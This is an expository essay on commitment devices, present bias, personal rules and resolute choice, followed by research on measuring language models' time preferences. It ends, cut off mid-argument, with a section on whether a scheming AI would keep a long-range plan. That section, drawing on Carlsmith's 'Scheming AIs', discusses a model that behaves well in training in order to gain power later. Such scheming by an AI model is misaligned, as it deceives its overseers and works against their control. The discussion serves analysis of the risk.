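Economists often treat the choice of a commitment device as a sign of present bias. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with more than 1,200 gym members. Participants could choose between an unconditional payment and a contract that paid the same amount only if they went to the gym often enough. Many chose the contract, and it increased their attendance.

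The researchers also offered contracts that paid only people who went to the gym less often. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make someone want both. Some participants probably misunderstood the offer, chose carelessly or felt that they ought to accept. Such people would presumably accept either contract, so a trial that offers only the sensible one will count them as sophisticated.

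Taking a contract also had little relation to separate measures of how present-biased people were or thought they were. When Carrera and colleagues gave some participants information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, those participants became less interested in commitment. This contradicts the simple theory, in which people who know their weakness want to be bound, but it makes sense if many had accepted because they were overconfident about meeting the target. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off on average, and that paying everyone a small amount per visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

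This is a serious problem for studies that rely on one choice made in a few minutes, such as setting deadlines in a laboratory. It is less of a problem for Kaur and colleagues' data-entry workers, who chose their contracts repeatedly over many months. Present bias predicts that people will work harder as payday approaches. The workers who did so noticeably benefited most from the contracts, and this relationship grew stronger with experience, a pattern that careless choices would be unlikely to produce. The smokers also had to keep depositing their own money, though a single deposit of 50 pesos counted as signing up.

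### Why few people pay for commitment

If many people are present-biased, it may seem odd that so few buy commitment. Bisin and Hyndman note that in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, where participants divided up transcription work, 59 per cent chose commitment when it was free. Hardly any would pay even 25 cents for it.

David Laibson offered an explanation in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015). In his model, someone who has to complete a task wants a commitment only under fairly special conditions: the person must expect to procrastinate, the commitment must be cheap, and how burdensome the task is must not vary much from day to day.

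Suppose someone has to write a referee report on Monday or Tuesday, and being late costs them an extra 2 on Tuesday. Their β is 0.8 and their δ is 1. On Sunday they can commit to writing it on Monday. Otherwise they will decide on Monday, when they know how busy they are that day but not how busy they will be on Tuesday. The average cost of writing the report is 10 on either day, so waiting until Tuesday has an expected cost of 12. On Monday they discount this to 9.6, so they put the report off if writing it that day would cost more.

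| Cost of writing the report each day | Expected cost without commitment | Expected cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 or 11, equally likely | 10.5 | 10 |
| 6 or 14, equally likely | 9 | 10 |

A sophisticate with a β of 0.8 who always faces a cost of 10 knows they will put the report off, so they want to commit. Committing would save them 2, but because that saving is in the future, they would pay at most 1.6 for it on Sunday. If the cost could be either 9 or 11, they would pay no more than 0.4, and even a little paperwork might deter them. If it could be either 6 or 14, they would rather not commit, because writing the report on a Monday when the cost is 14 is worse than being late.

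Low demand for commitment is therefore poor evidence against present bias. But by the same reasoning, strong demand should be unusual, so the high take-up in some experiments looks suspicious. Carrera and colleagues' results suggest one explanation.

People may also already have commitments that they didn't seek out. Ashraf and colleagues list mortgages, pension contributions and having too much tax withheld as ways people in rich countries commit themselves to saving. In poorer countries, many people join informal groups whose members pay into a common fund and take turns receiving it. Someone whose mortgage already forces them to save has little reason to open a locked account as well. Banks may also expect such accounts to be unprofitable because too few customers recognise their own weakness.

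Others may manage without any outside device. Bisin and Hyndman classified about 42 per cent of their students as present-biased, using survey answers that predicted who would set a deadline. These students finished later than the others when they had a single list to put in order, but were no slower when they had three, even without early deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman think that repeated tasks prompted these students to control themselves, perhaps by planning ahead or setting private deadlines. The evidence is indirect, because students who set deadlines also had more assignments and belonged to more clubs, so some of those classified as present-biased may simply have been busy.

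## Keeping a plan by personal rules and resolve

Bisin and Hyndman's present-biased students finished late when they had one list to sort, but not when they had three. Ainslie's theory of willpower suggests why repetition might help. A person who faces a temptation only once weighs it against a single larger reward, but one who expects to face it again can also consider what giving in today would mean for the later occasions.

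A philosopher's review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* illustrates the problem with a man like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning to work that evening and then spends the afternoon drinking. To keep his plan, he has to "get through" the hours in which he prefers the drink. With a k of 0.2 per day, a person choosing between the 60 and the 100 has to get through about four days. They start to prefer the 60 two and a half days before it arrives and, if it stays available, go on preferring it until the 100 is three and a third days away. Without a lock or a penalty, something else has to make them wait during that time.

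Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, argues that the best way to keep a plan is self-prediction. The person treats today's choice as a precedent that predicts what they will do whenever the same choice comes up. A personal rule is a policy of treating one choice as deciding the whole series. Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that a person can want to smoke one cigarette while not wanting to smoke cigarettes in general. With a rule, the person decides whether to smoke in general instead of whether to smoke this one cigarette. Unlike precommitment, a rule needs no preparation.

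### The value of a series

Suppose the choice between 60 at once and 100 five days later comes up on day 10 and every ten days after that. On day 10, the second pair is ten days away and worth 20 and 25, as the first pair was on day 0. The table adds up the values on day 10 of always taking the 60 and of always waiting.

| Choices counted together | Always take the 60 | Always wait for the 100 |
|---|---|---|
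| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 |
| 3 | 92 | 91.7 |
| 4 | 100.6 | 104.2 |

Waiting loses 10 on the first choice but gains something on every later one, because both rewards are then on the flatter part of the curve. Over three choices the gains almost cover the loss, and over four they exceed it. The person has the same k as before and, on the first choice alone, still prefers today's 60 to the later 100. They wait because they are comparing the total value of four smaller rewards with that of four larger ones. Psychologists call this choice bundling.

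Bundling does not change an exponential discounter's choice. With a δ of 0.85, the 60 and the 100 are worth 60 and 44.4 on day 10. Later pairs are worth less, but in every pair the second reward is worth 74 per cent of the first. Over four choices, the 60s are worth 74.6 in total and the 100s 55.2, and the person takes the 60 however many choices are bundled.

*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains in Cigarette Smokers* calls the effect a prediction unique to hyperbolic discounting, as opposed to exponential. But beta-delta discounting can also predict it. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, two choices are enough, since always taking the 60 is worth 60 + 30 = 90 and always waiting is worth 50 + 50 = 100. If δ is 0.95 per day, however, no number of choices is enough, because the person loses about 21 by waiting on day 10, and all the later gains, continued for ever,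 total only about 13.

Ainslie's objection to beta-delta discounting, in his 2012 paper on "eyes open" self-control, applies here. On a hyperbola, the later gains shrink so slowly that their sum has no upper limit, so a long enough series always favours waiting. But a personal rule of this kind can help only a moderately impatient person, not a very impatient one. If k is 1 instead of 0.2, the series has to contain more than 100,000 choices, which would take over 3,000 years at one every ten days.

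### Why one choice should affect the next

On day 10 the person could also follow a third policy: take the 60 now and wait on every later occasion. Over four choices this is worth 60 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 114.2, which is more than either policy in the table. They will keep the rule only if they doubt that they could stop after one exception.

The doubt has to be fairly strong to make waiting the better choice. Suppose that waiting today would make them certain to wait on the next three occasions, and that taking the 60 today would leave some chance that they would take it on all three. Waiting is better only if that chance is above 74 per cent. If ten choices are at stake, it need only be above 35 per cent.

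One objection is that a choice can be evidence about later choices without affecting them. If the person is weak-willed, they will take the 60 on day 20 whatever they do on day 10. Waiting on day 10 to get better news would only hide the weakness, just as avoiding the doctor would hide a smoker's illness without preventing it.

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) answers this objection with a model in which one choice affects later ones by changing what people believe about themselves. In the model, people can't fully remember how strong a past temptation felt, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A lapse on day 10 therefore lowers a person's opinion of their willpower on day 20, and if they then expect to fail anyway, restraint no longer seems worth the effort. This effect seems quite likely in someone who has just started trying to give up smoking, but less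 likely in someone who has tried and failed twenty times, since they would learn little from one more lapse.

In Ainslie's version, a person's choice depends on their forecast of their future choices, and that forecast depends in turn on what they choose now. A person who expects to wait in future has a series of 100s to protect, so they wait, which confirms the expectation. Someone with the same k who expects to give in has no such series to protect, so they take the 60, which confirms theirs. Ainslie accepts that, on his account, the rewards on offer don't determine a unique choice. This may well be true of people, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because either choice is consistent with it unless someone has measured what the person expected.

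### Tests in rats and people

In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) tested the arithmetic on eight rats. One lever immediately gave between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar solution, depending on the session, and the other gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press produced one delivery in the standalone condition, but in the bundled condition it produced the chosen delivery three times, at six-second intervals, before the rat could choose again.

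If k were 1 per second, Mazur's equation predicts that a rat would be indifferent between the delayed reward and about 37 microlitres immediately. With three deliveries per press, the immediate amount would rise to about 51 microlitres. The rats became more patient in the bundled condition, mainly when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, where neither lever was an obvious choice. The effect was clear in the first half of the 72 sessions (p < 0.001) and weaker in the second half (p = 0.03).

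Rats in the bundled condition received three times as much per press but stopped pressing sooner. They took about 56 rewards per session, compared with 54 in the other condition, so total consumption can't explain much of the difference.

In people, the magnitude effect could make waiting for a series more attractive simply because its total is larger, so Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, kept the totals the same. They offered 252 people hypothetical choices between $500 now and $1,000 later, either as single payments or divided into three or nine instalments. The instalments were equally spaced, and each part of the $1,000 came one interval after the matching part of the $500. The task adjusted the interval until the two options were about equally attractive.

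| Payments per choice | Interval participants accepted | Interval Mazur's equation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | (sets k) |
| 3 | 443 days | about 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | about 653 days |

The table's predictions are for someone who would wait 266 days for the single payment. An exponential discounter would accept 266 days in every row. Stein and Madden made a separate prediction for each participant and found that the average error did not differ significantly from zero, although people varied too much for them to show that this average was negligible.

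That is impressive for an equation that predicted individual preference reversals so badly, but participants may have reached similar answers in an easier way. Valuing nine instalments spread over many years is hard, and a participant who gave up could just compare the totals and pick the $1,000. This short cut would have been more tempting when there were more instalments.

Both experiments were designed so that one choice determined all the rewards. They show that people and rats are more willing to wait when they have to choose a whole series at once, but not that either treats separate choices as a series, which is the distinctive part of Ainslie's theory.

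Kirby and Guastello came closer to testing that in 2001. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes their design. Three groups of participants chose between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards on several occasions, such as today, in two weeks and in four weeks. The "free" group chose afresh each time, while the "forced" group made one choice that applied to every occasion. The "suggested" group could also choose afresh each time, but the experimenters told them at the start that people's first choice usually predicts their later ones. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues later used the same design with smokers.

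In both studies, the forced group was the most patient and the free group the least. However, Stein and Madden note that the suggestion in Kirby and Guastello's study had a significant effect on choices of food but not of money. Hofmeyr and colleagues found a significant effect on smokers' choices of money.

The suggested group provides the best evidence for personal rules, because these people stayed free to take the smaller reward next time. They may have waited because they saw their first choice as a precedent. They may also have taken the experimenters' remark as a hint that sensible people think ahead.

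Linking choices together can also weaken self-control. In other experiments, people who saw a choice as the first of several similar ones showed less self-control, apparently because they could indulge now and plan to choose the better option next time. That plan is the policy worth 114.2 in the example. Thinking about later choices helps only if the person believes that today's choice will affect those choices.

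### Excuses, lapses and rigid rules

The best policy on day 10 is to make one exception and then keep the rule, so a tempted person has a reason to look for a difference between today and every other day. A birthday is a fairly safe excuse because it comes only once a year and the person can't invent another, but tiredness is a poor one because the person will be tired again on day 20. Ainslie therefore stresses the value of bright lines. "No alcohol" leaves less to argue about than "not too much alcohol", even for someone who would not be harmed by a little.

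A personal rule works because the person treats each choice as a precedent for later ones, but this also makes the rule fragile. After one lapse, the person may expect more, and the later rewards of 100 then stop counting in favour of waiting. The next choice is again between 60 and 50, so a lapse can do far more damage than the loss of a single reward. Excuses weaken a rule beforehand, but they can help to save it after a lapse, because a lapse that the person can explain as an exception does less damage.

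A rule can also be too strong. Suppose the person expects to face 50 such choices and is sure that one exception would make them take the early reward on all the others. If today's early reward were worth 105 instead of 60, they would still turn it down and wait five days for 100, because they would see taking the larger, earlier reward as a threat to the rule. Bénabou and Tirole use their model to explain compulsive behaviour such as miserliness and overwork, in which people keep to a rule that no longer serves them because they fear what breaking it would reveal.

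After enough repetition, people may not need to think about precedents. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, note that a policy such as always drinking water with meals can become a habit. They also cite research in which the people with the fewest self-control problems stood out for doing more by habit, not for being better at overriding their impulses. But nobody can rely on habit while the policy is still new and the temptation is familiar.

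### Resolute choice, regret and reconsideration

A bundled series gives the person a reason to wait that they accept on day 10, because by their preferences that day, waiting is worth 104.2 and not waiting is worth 100.6. Some philosophers think it can be rational to wait even if the choice will never come up again, when waiting is worth only 50 and not waiting is worth 60.

Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person adopts the plan that seems best at the start and carries it out because they adopted it, even if a fresh comparison would favour something else. His argument is largely practical. A sophisticate would pay up to 5 on day 0 to remove the 60, whereas a resolute person gets the 100 without paying anything. With the cinema coupon, a resolute person can wait for the film worth 13, while a sophisticate uses it on the film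 worth 3 because they can't trust themselves to wait.

McClennen also argues that being resolute can benefit the later self as well as the earlier one. Suppose the person would otherwise buy a lock, with a fee of 4 due on day 10. With the lock, they would have a reward worth 50 to them on that day but pay 4, leaving 46, whereas a resolute person would have the full 50. So even on day 10, resolve is better than the lock. But if no lock is in place on day 10, the person is choosing between options worth 50 and 60, and it is hard to see why a fee they have already avoided should count.

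Michael Bratman gives plans a more limited authority. In his planning theory, an intention differs from a strong desire because it settles a question, so the person can stop deliberating and make further plans that depend on the answer. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday can book a hotel without reconsidering the trip every hour. Plans couldn't do this if people dropped them at every change of mood, so a rational person's intentions need some stability.

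For cases of temptation, Bratman adds a test of anticipated regret. It can be rational to stick to a plan against one's present preference if one would later be glad to have kept it and would regret abandoning it. In the example, a person who takes the 60 and still counts it at its full value will start to regret the choice less than two days later, when the 100 they gave up is close enough to be worth more than 60. The person on day 10 can foresee this, so they have a reason to wait that doesn't depend on future choices.

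But it isn't obvious why the person should act on a regret they don't yet feel. The preference on day 15 is just another preference held at a particular time. Perhaps it deserves more weight because by then the temptation has passed and the person is living with the result. That seems right for most drinkers and smokers. It is less convincing for someone who works through every holiday and is glad of the money in retirement.

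Richard Holton focuses more on whether people reconsider their resolutions, which he describes as intentions formed to withstand desires they expect to have later. He defines weakness of will as being too ready to revise such resolutions, whereas philosophers had traditionally defined it as acting against one's better judgement. Temptation tends to corrupt judgement, so a smoker who reconsiders when tempted may sincerely conclude that one cigarette would be fine. Holton argues that it can be rational to have a policy of not reconsidering at such times.

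On day 10, then, Holton's person doesn't compare 60 with 50 at all. In Ainslie's bargaining, by contrast, the person compares whole series and finds that waiting is better. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) distinguishes the two methods as resolve, which treats the choice as a test case, and suppression, which keeps attention away from the temptation. Suppression is tiring, and it may be nearly impossible when the 60 is available and has to be refused again every hour.

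### The toxin puzzle

If having adopted a plan is itself a reason to carry it out, that reason should still apply after the plan's benefits have arrived. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the benefits come first. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if it is there, the money will be in their account by ten the next morning. They don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

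A day of illness is worth enduring for a million dollars, so the person would gladly drink if they had to. But by the afternoon they will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make them ill. At midnight they know this and expect to change their mind, which means they don't really intend to drink. The contract forbids them to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking.

Kavka concludes that reasons for acting limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. The person in his toxin puzzle would get a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but has no reason to drink it. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention just by deciding to. The most prominent dissenters are McClennen and David Gauthier.

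McClennen holds that the best plan available at midnight is to intend to drink and then drink, and that a resolute person can carry it out. Gauthier similarly argues that carrying out a plan is rational if it leaves the person better off than if they had never adopted it. Someone who drinks has the million and is ill for a day, which is better than being healthy without the money. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticises both responses, which closely connect whether it is rational to form an intention with whether it is rational to carry it out.

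Bratman's test separates the toxin from ordinary temptation. Someone who waits for the 100 will be glad on day 15, but someone who drinks the toxin will spend the evening sick and wishing they hadn't drunk it, since they would have been just as rich without it. Under the test, they should not drink. If they foresee this at midnight, they can't form the intention and don't get the money.

Holton's account is harder to apply. A person who never reconsidered the plan would drink the toxin. But the usual justification for not reconsidering is that temptation clouds judgement, and a person who reconsiders the next morning is thinking clearly.

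A personal rule could give the person a reason to drink. Kavka notes that a promise to oneself would help anyone who takes pride in never breaking such promises, but he stipulates that the person in the puzzle isn't like that. If the billionaire repeated the offer every week, refusing to drink once might leave the person unable to form the intention again, so accepting an afternoon of sickness would protect a lot of future money. However, this changes the puzzle, because drinking would then have a consequence that matters to the person.

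### Is it irrational to follow a plan one no longer prefers?

The main objection to resolute choice applies to both the toxin puzzle and ordinary temptation. For a single choice between the 60 and the 100, the objection is as follows.

1. On day 10, the person prefers 60 immediately to 100 on day 15.
2. They have learned nothing new since day 0, and the fact that they made a plan doesn't change what either option will bring.
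3. What it is rational to do at any moment depends only on the options available then and on the person's preferences and beliefs at that moment.
4. So it is rational to take the 60 and irrational to wait because of the plan.

Ainslie can accept the third premise and reject the second. If waiting strengthens the person's confidence in a rule, each option has consequences beyond its payoff of 60 or 100. Once those consequences are included, the person may prefer to wait, in which case the first premise is false of the full comparison. This reply is the least controversial, but it fails when the choice is a one-off or too few later choices depend on it.

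McClennen rejects the third premise because a person who follows it will do worse over time, by their own standards, than one who doesn't. Defenders of the premise reply that this is a reason to want to be resolute, just as the million dollars is a reason to want to intend to drink the toxin, but it doesn't show that each resolute act is rational. Their reply is strong against drinking the toxin, which brings nothing but illness. It is weaker against waiting for the 100, because waiting still brings something the person wanted before the temptation arose and will want again once it has passed.

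Bratman also rejects the third premise as it stands, because he thinks a person who acts over time should consider how they will see the plan at its end. A defender could restore the premise by counting the wish to avoid regret among the person's present preferences. But if that wish were strong enough, the person would prefer to wait, and the first premise would be false. The disagreement therefore matters only when the person foresees the regret and still prefers the 60.

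Holton can accept most of the argument, including that someone who reconsidered on day 10 would find it rational to take the 60, and add that it was rational not to reconsider. People rely on conclusions without re-examining them all the time, and they are right to do so when a second look would be less reliable than the first. This is a possible reply to anyone who objects that his view makes rationality depend on not reconsidering.

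*Resolution and Resolve* makes the more general complaint that philosophers have adopted the third premise from economics without enough scrutiny, though it acknowledges that it doesn't argue for this in full. The premise does need support, because it gives the person's day 10 preferences complete authority on day 10 and their preferences on every other day none, when the dispute is about which preferences should count. Rejecting the premise doesn't show that the day 0 preferences should win instead, since a plan can be foolish from the start.

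Defenders of resolute choice have to allow for emergencies. If the early reward turns out to be worth 150, the person should take it, as they would have wanted on day 0. McClennen's argument permits this because it applies only when circumstances have developed as the person expected. But the person has to recognize an emergency without reconsidering the whole plan, and on day 10 they will be inclined to see emergencies where there are none. One remedy is to decide on day 0 which events will count, as the Green Bank did for its locked accounts. At the bank, someone other than the depositor could check the claim, but a person with a private resolution has to judge their own excuses while they want the 60.

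## Time preferences measured in language models

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and, increasingly, to carry out tasks with many steps. To test whether these models favour the near future, researchers have mostly used the same methods as with people. They prompt the model with choices between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward, record its answers, and calculate a discount rate from them.

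### What a model's discount rate measures

A questionnaire by Kirby and colleagues contains 27 such choices, including one between $31 today and $85 in seven days. By Mazur's equation, someone with a k of about 0.25 per day is indifferent between these, and anyone with a lower k waits. Each question has its own point of indifference, so the answers to all 27 narrow down a person's k. The same calculation can be used to estimate k from a language model's answers.

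But nobody pays the model, and it doesn't have to wait seven days. It chose the $85 only in the sense that it produced the text of that option. Many experiments with people also use hypothetical money, but people have waited for real money and spent it, so their answers may predict what they would do with a real offer. A language model has no expenses, and no time passes for it between the question and the payment. Its k therefore summarizes how it answers one kind of question. That could still be useful, because a model that gives impatient answers might also give its users impatient advice or choose impatiently on their behalf, though researchers would have to check this separately.

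### The shape of the curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model would choose half the time. Dividing $1,000 by this amount gives the weight that the model's answers imply for money received after that delay.

A hyperbola closely fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential fitted them poorly. Across the models compared, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse as the models got larger.

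Mazeika and colleagues call this result "highly significant" because they think it implies that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future. But a hyperbolic curve can give the distant future less weight than an exponential one. For example, $1,000 in five years is worth about $16 now on a hyperbola with a k of 1 per month, compared with $547 on an exponential that falls by 1 per cent a month.

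The shape also has the same rival explanations in models as in people. For example, the models may simply respond too weakly to the length of the delay, which researchers could test with Enke and colleagues' mirror task.

Some models' answers don't produce a sensible discount curve. Mazeika and colleagues left such models out of their main analysis, so their trend with size describes only the remaining models. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several fairly small models with payments of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. Anyone who discounts the future, whether exponentially or hyperbolically, should want a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models didn't show this pattern, with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B the clearest exception. When the smaller Qwen3-4B generated reasoning before answering, its answers seemed to imply a smaller premium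 for a longer wait. One could still fit Mazur's equation to answers that lack the expected pattern, but the resulting k would mean very little.

### Patient by one method and impatient by another

In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo fitted Mazur's equation to language models' answers about sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do.

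Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite when they used Kirby's questionnaire. The discount rate k was 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, compared with 0.013 for the human comparison group. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at the human rate and in 625 days at a k of 0.0016. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the models' rates as 3 to 8 times lower than the human rate, but the figure of 3 comes from prompts that told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user. Without those prompts, the rates were 5 to 8 times lower.

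They then tried a second method on the two Qwen models. For each of the 27 questions, they varied the delayed sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model's answer switched. They repeated the search with prompts that made the models reason step by step.

| Model | k from the questionnaire | Questions with a switching point | Median k at those points |
|---|---|---|---|
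| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, step by step | – | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, step by step | – | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |

By the second method, both models look more impatient than the human comparison group. If their answers followed Mazur's equation, the two methods would give roughly the same k. Instead, the estimates differ by a factor of seven for Qwen3-4B and about 36 for Qwen3-8B, although the latter figure is based on only eight questions. No single k therefore describes either model. The conflict with Ross, Kim and Lo needn't reflect any change in the models since 2024, because a change of method is enough to produce such a conflict.

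Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-4B more impatient. With a k of 0.0025, it should have waited a week for anything above about $31.54 instead of taking $31 today. When it reasoned first, it chose the $31 even over $620 in a week. Its reasoning was a stock sentence about how useful it is to have money immediately, repeated across questions largely regardless of the sums.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that reasoning made Qwen3-8B "paradoxically" patient, but this happened when the prompt told the model to answer as a heroin user. In that role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and described waiting as good for recovery in its reasoning. However, in the search for switching points, the same persona had a median k of 0.012 with reasoning and 0.002 without it, which suggests that reasoning made the model less patient.

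### The deadline test

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most of the 960 prompts stated a time horizon for the decision. If the horizon was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so a model that took the horizon into account should have chosen it.

Only large commercial models reliably chose the $20,000. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of its GPT-5.4 did so in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 24 per cent. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 50 per cent because it mostly picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, its answer changed at least 94 per cent of the time.

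Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed by following a crude rule, taking the earlier payment whenever the horizon was under ten years, without working out which payment would arrive in time. They note that at a horizon of exactly ten years, these models switched from almost never choosing the later sum to almost always choosing it. But the later sum arrives at ten years, so correct answers would switch there too. The argument is stronger for the smaller Claude models, whose answers at horizons of 20 and 50 years depended on the order of the options. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum at those horizons at least 97 per cent of the time, so its answers give no sign of a crude rule.

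The test measures a model's skill at noticing that a payment would come too late. It is a poor measure of patience, because a person with any discount rate k could pass it.

In a separate experiment, altering the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 while it was running raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, though stronger interventions made its writing worse.

### From answers to motives

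A model could give patient or impatient answers because it is imitating human text. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last, and the models had to name the first question on which they would choose the later payment. When asked to explain its answer, a DeepSeek model wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated what a typical person would choose. It also mentioned David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting. When the researchers gave it the list again, it switched to the later payment at question 5 instead of question 7.

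A model's explanations of its choices are weak evidence, because they are generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. In one example from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's reasoning favoured $14 today, but its final answer was to wait for $280.

In the ordinary questionnaire, the heroin-user persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models. Among real people, heroin patients had a k about 1.9 times that of the comparison group. Changing the prompt therefore made the models reproduce part of a known difference between two groups of people. The models' usual answers may also be those of a character, such as an assistant that gives sensible financial advice. That would explain why their questionnaire scores are so much lower than people's, while imitation of the average person would not.

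A model's answers can be useful even if they are imitation. If a model imitated a patient person in everything it did, one could predict its behaviour as if it were patient. But its answers would have to stay the same when only the presentation changes, and often they don't. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' judgements depend on the method of asking, the order of the options and the surface wording.

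Averages can hide the effect of option order. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues left out the time horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time it was presented second but only 23 per cent of the time when it was presented first. The average of 62 per cent looks like a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose the ten-year payment in either position, so they seem to have a stable tendency. But the later sums amount to a return of between 18 and 40 per cent a year, so choosing them hardly requires unusual patience.

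Consistent answers don't always indicate a preference. Mazyaki and colleagues told language models to be future-oriented in some prompts and present-oriented in others. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both generate reasoning before they answer, changed their choices about as much as the instructions required. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented, and its answers were scattered. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. It would therefore appear to have firm preferences in a test that only repeated a question, but it may have been ignoring most of the prompt.

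The best case for treating models' answers as preferences comes from the rest of Mazeika and colleagues' study, which compared 500 outcomes in pairs. The largest models produced cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 per cent of the time. Tak and colleagues found that models which reason before answering did better on tests of consistency, including one that swapped the order of options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that nine models' choices of flights, restaurants and products varied more between models than between wordings of the prompt. None of those choices was about time, however, and the answers of Claude Haiku, a recent commercial model, still depended heavily on the order of two dated payments. Larger models probably do have more stable tendencies, but a model can tend to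 name the same option without wanting the reward, and none of these questionnaires gave the models anything to gain or lose.

### Questions asked only once

All of these measurements are static, meaning that they rely on answers given at one time. In Halevy's study, answers given on one day misclassified 40 of 117 students, and there is no reason to expect such answers to be more accurate for language models.

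The questionnaires don't even establish static reversals. The questions from Kirby and from Mazeika and colleagues always include an immediate payment, so they can't show which payment a model would choose if both were in the future. Mazyaki and colleagues' list never includes an immediate payment, so β cancels out in the beta-delta model and the answers can't be used to measure present bias. Tak and colleagues did ask questions that could detect a reversal, such as $20 today or $25 in two weeks, and $20 in four weeks or $25 in six. But their analysis used only the premium and the delay between the payments, so it treated these two choices as the same.

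No study published so far in 2026 appears to have asked an agent to rank two dated rewards and then asked the same agent again as the dates approached. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest, with a 20-step task. At each step, an agent can take 1 point and end the task, or continue and receive 2 points if it lasts to the end. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses a similar approach with several agents over a series of minutes.

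The 20-step task tests persistence, but it doesn't test for the reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts, because the single point is always available immediately while the 2 points keep getting closer. By Mazur's equation, an agent with a k above 0.05 per step should take the single point at the start, when the larger reward is 20 steps away. An agent with a lower k should wait, and it has more reason to wait at every later step. An exponential discounter that starts out waiting also has more reason to continue at each step. Discounting at a constant k or δ therefore can't explain why an agent would wait for ten steps and then give up. Random variation in its answers might explain it, as might seeing what other agents have done, which some versions of the task allow.

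The wording also encourages the agent to imitate text it was trained on. To take the single point, it has to write "I eat the marshmallow", an obvious reference to an experiment on children's self-control that will have been in any large model's training data. A test of dynamic inconsistency would use less familiar wording and put both rewards in the future, for example 60 points at step 10 and 100 at step 15. The points would make some difference to the rest of the agent's task. The researchers would record its choice at the start and let it choose again at step 10.

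## Would a trained agent keep a long-range plan?

Some worries about advanced AI depend on an agent that can wait. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines whether a model might behave well in training in order to help itself, or other AI systems, gain power later. He calls such a model a schemer, and considers one trained with ordinary methods that is somewhat above human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. He puts the chance at about 25 per cent that this motive would explain a substantial part of the good performance of a model meeting those conditions.

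For a scheming AI system, power is the larger-later reward. People often fail to wait for such rewards, so one might hope that an AI would fail too.

An agent will carry out a long-range plan only if it cares about outcomes that far ahead, is able to pursue them, and still prefers the plan when a nearer gain appears. Carlsmith describes a model that doesn't care far enough ahead. Its training episodes last ten minutes and it wants gold coins over the next six months, but it couldn't gain power for at least a year, so it has no reason to wait for power, however consistent its preferences are. Another agent might care about a distant outcome but lack the skill to bring it about. A dynamically inconsistent agent wants the distant outcome and could achieve it, but comes to prefer a nearer gain along the way.

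### How inconsistency could break a plan

The argument that inconsistency would break such plans is as follows.

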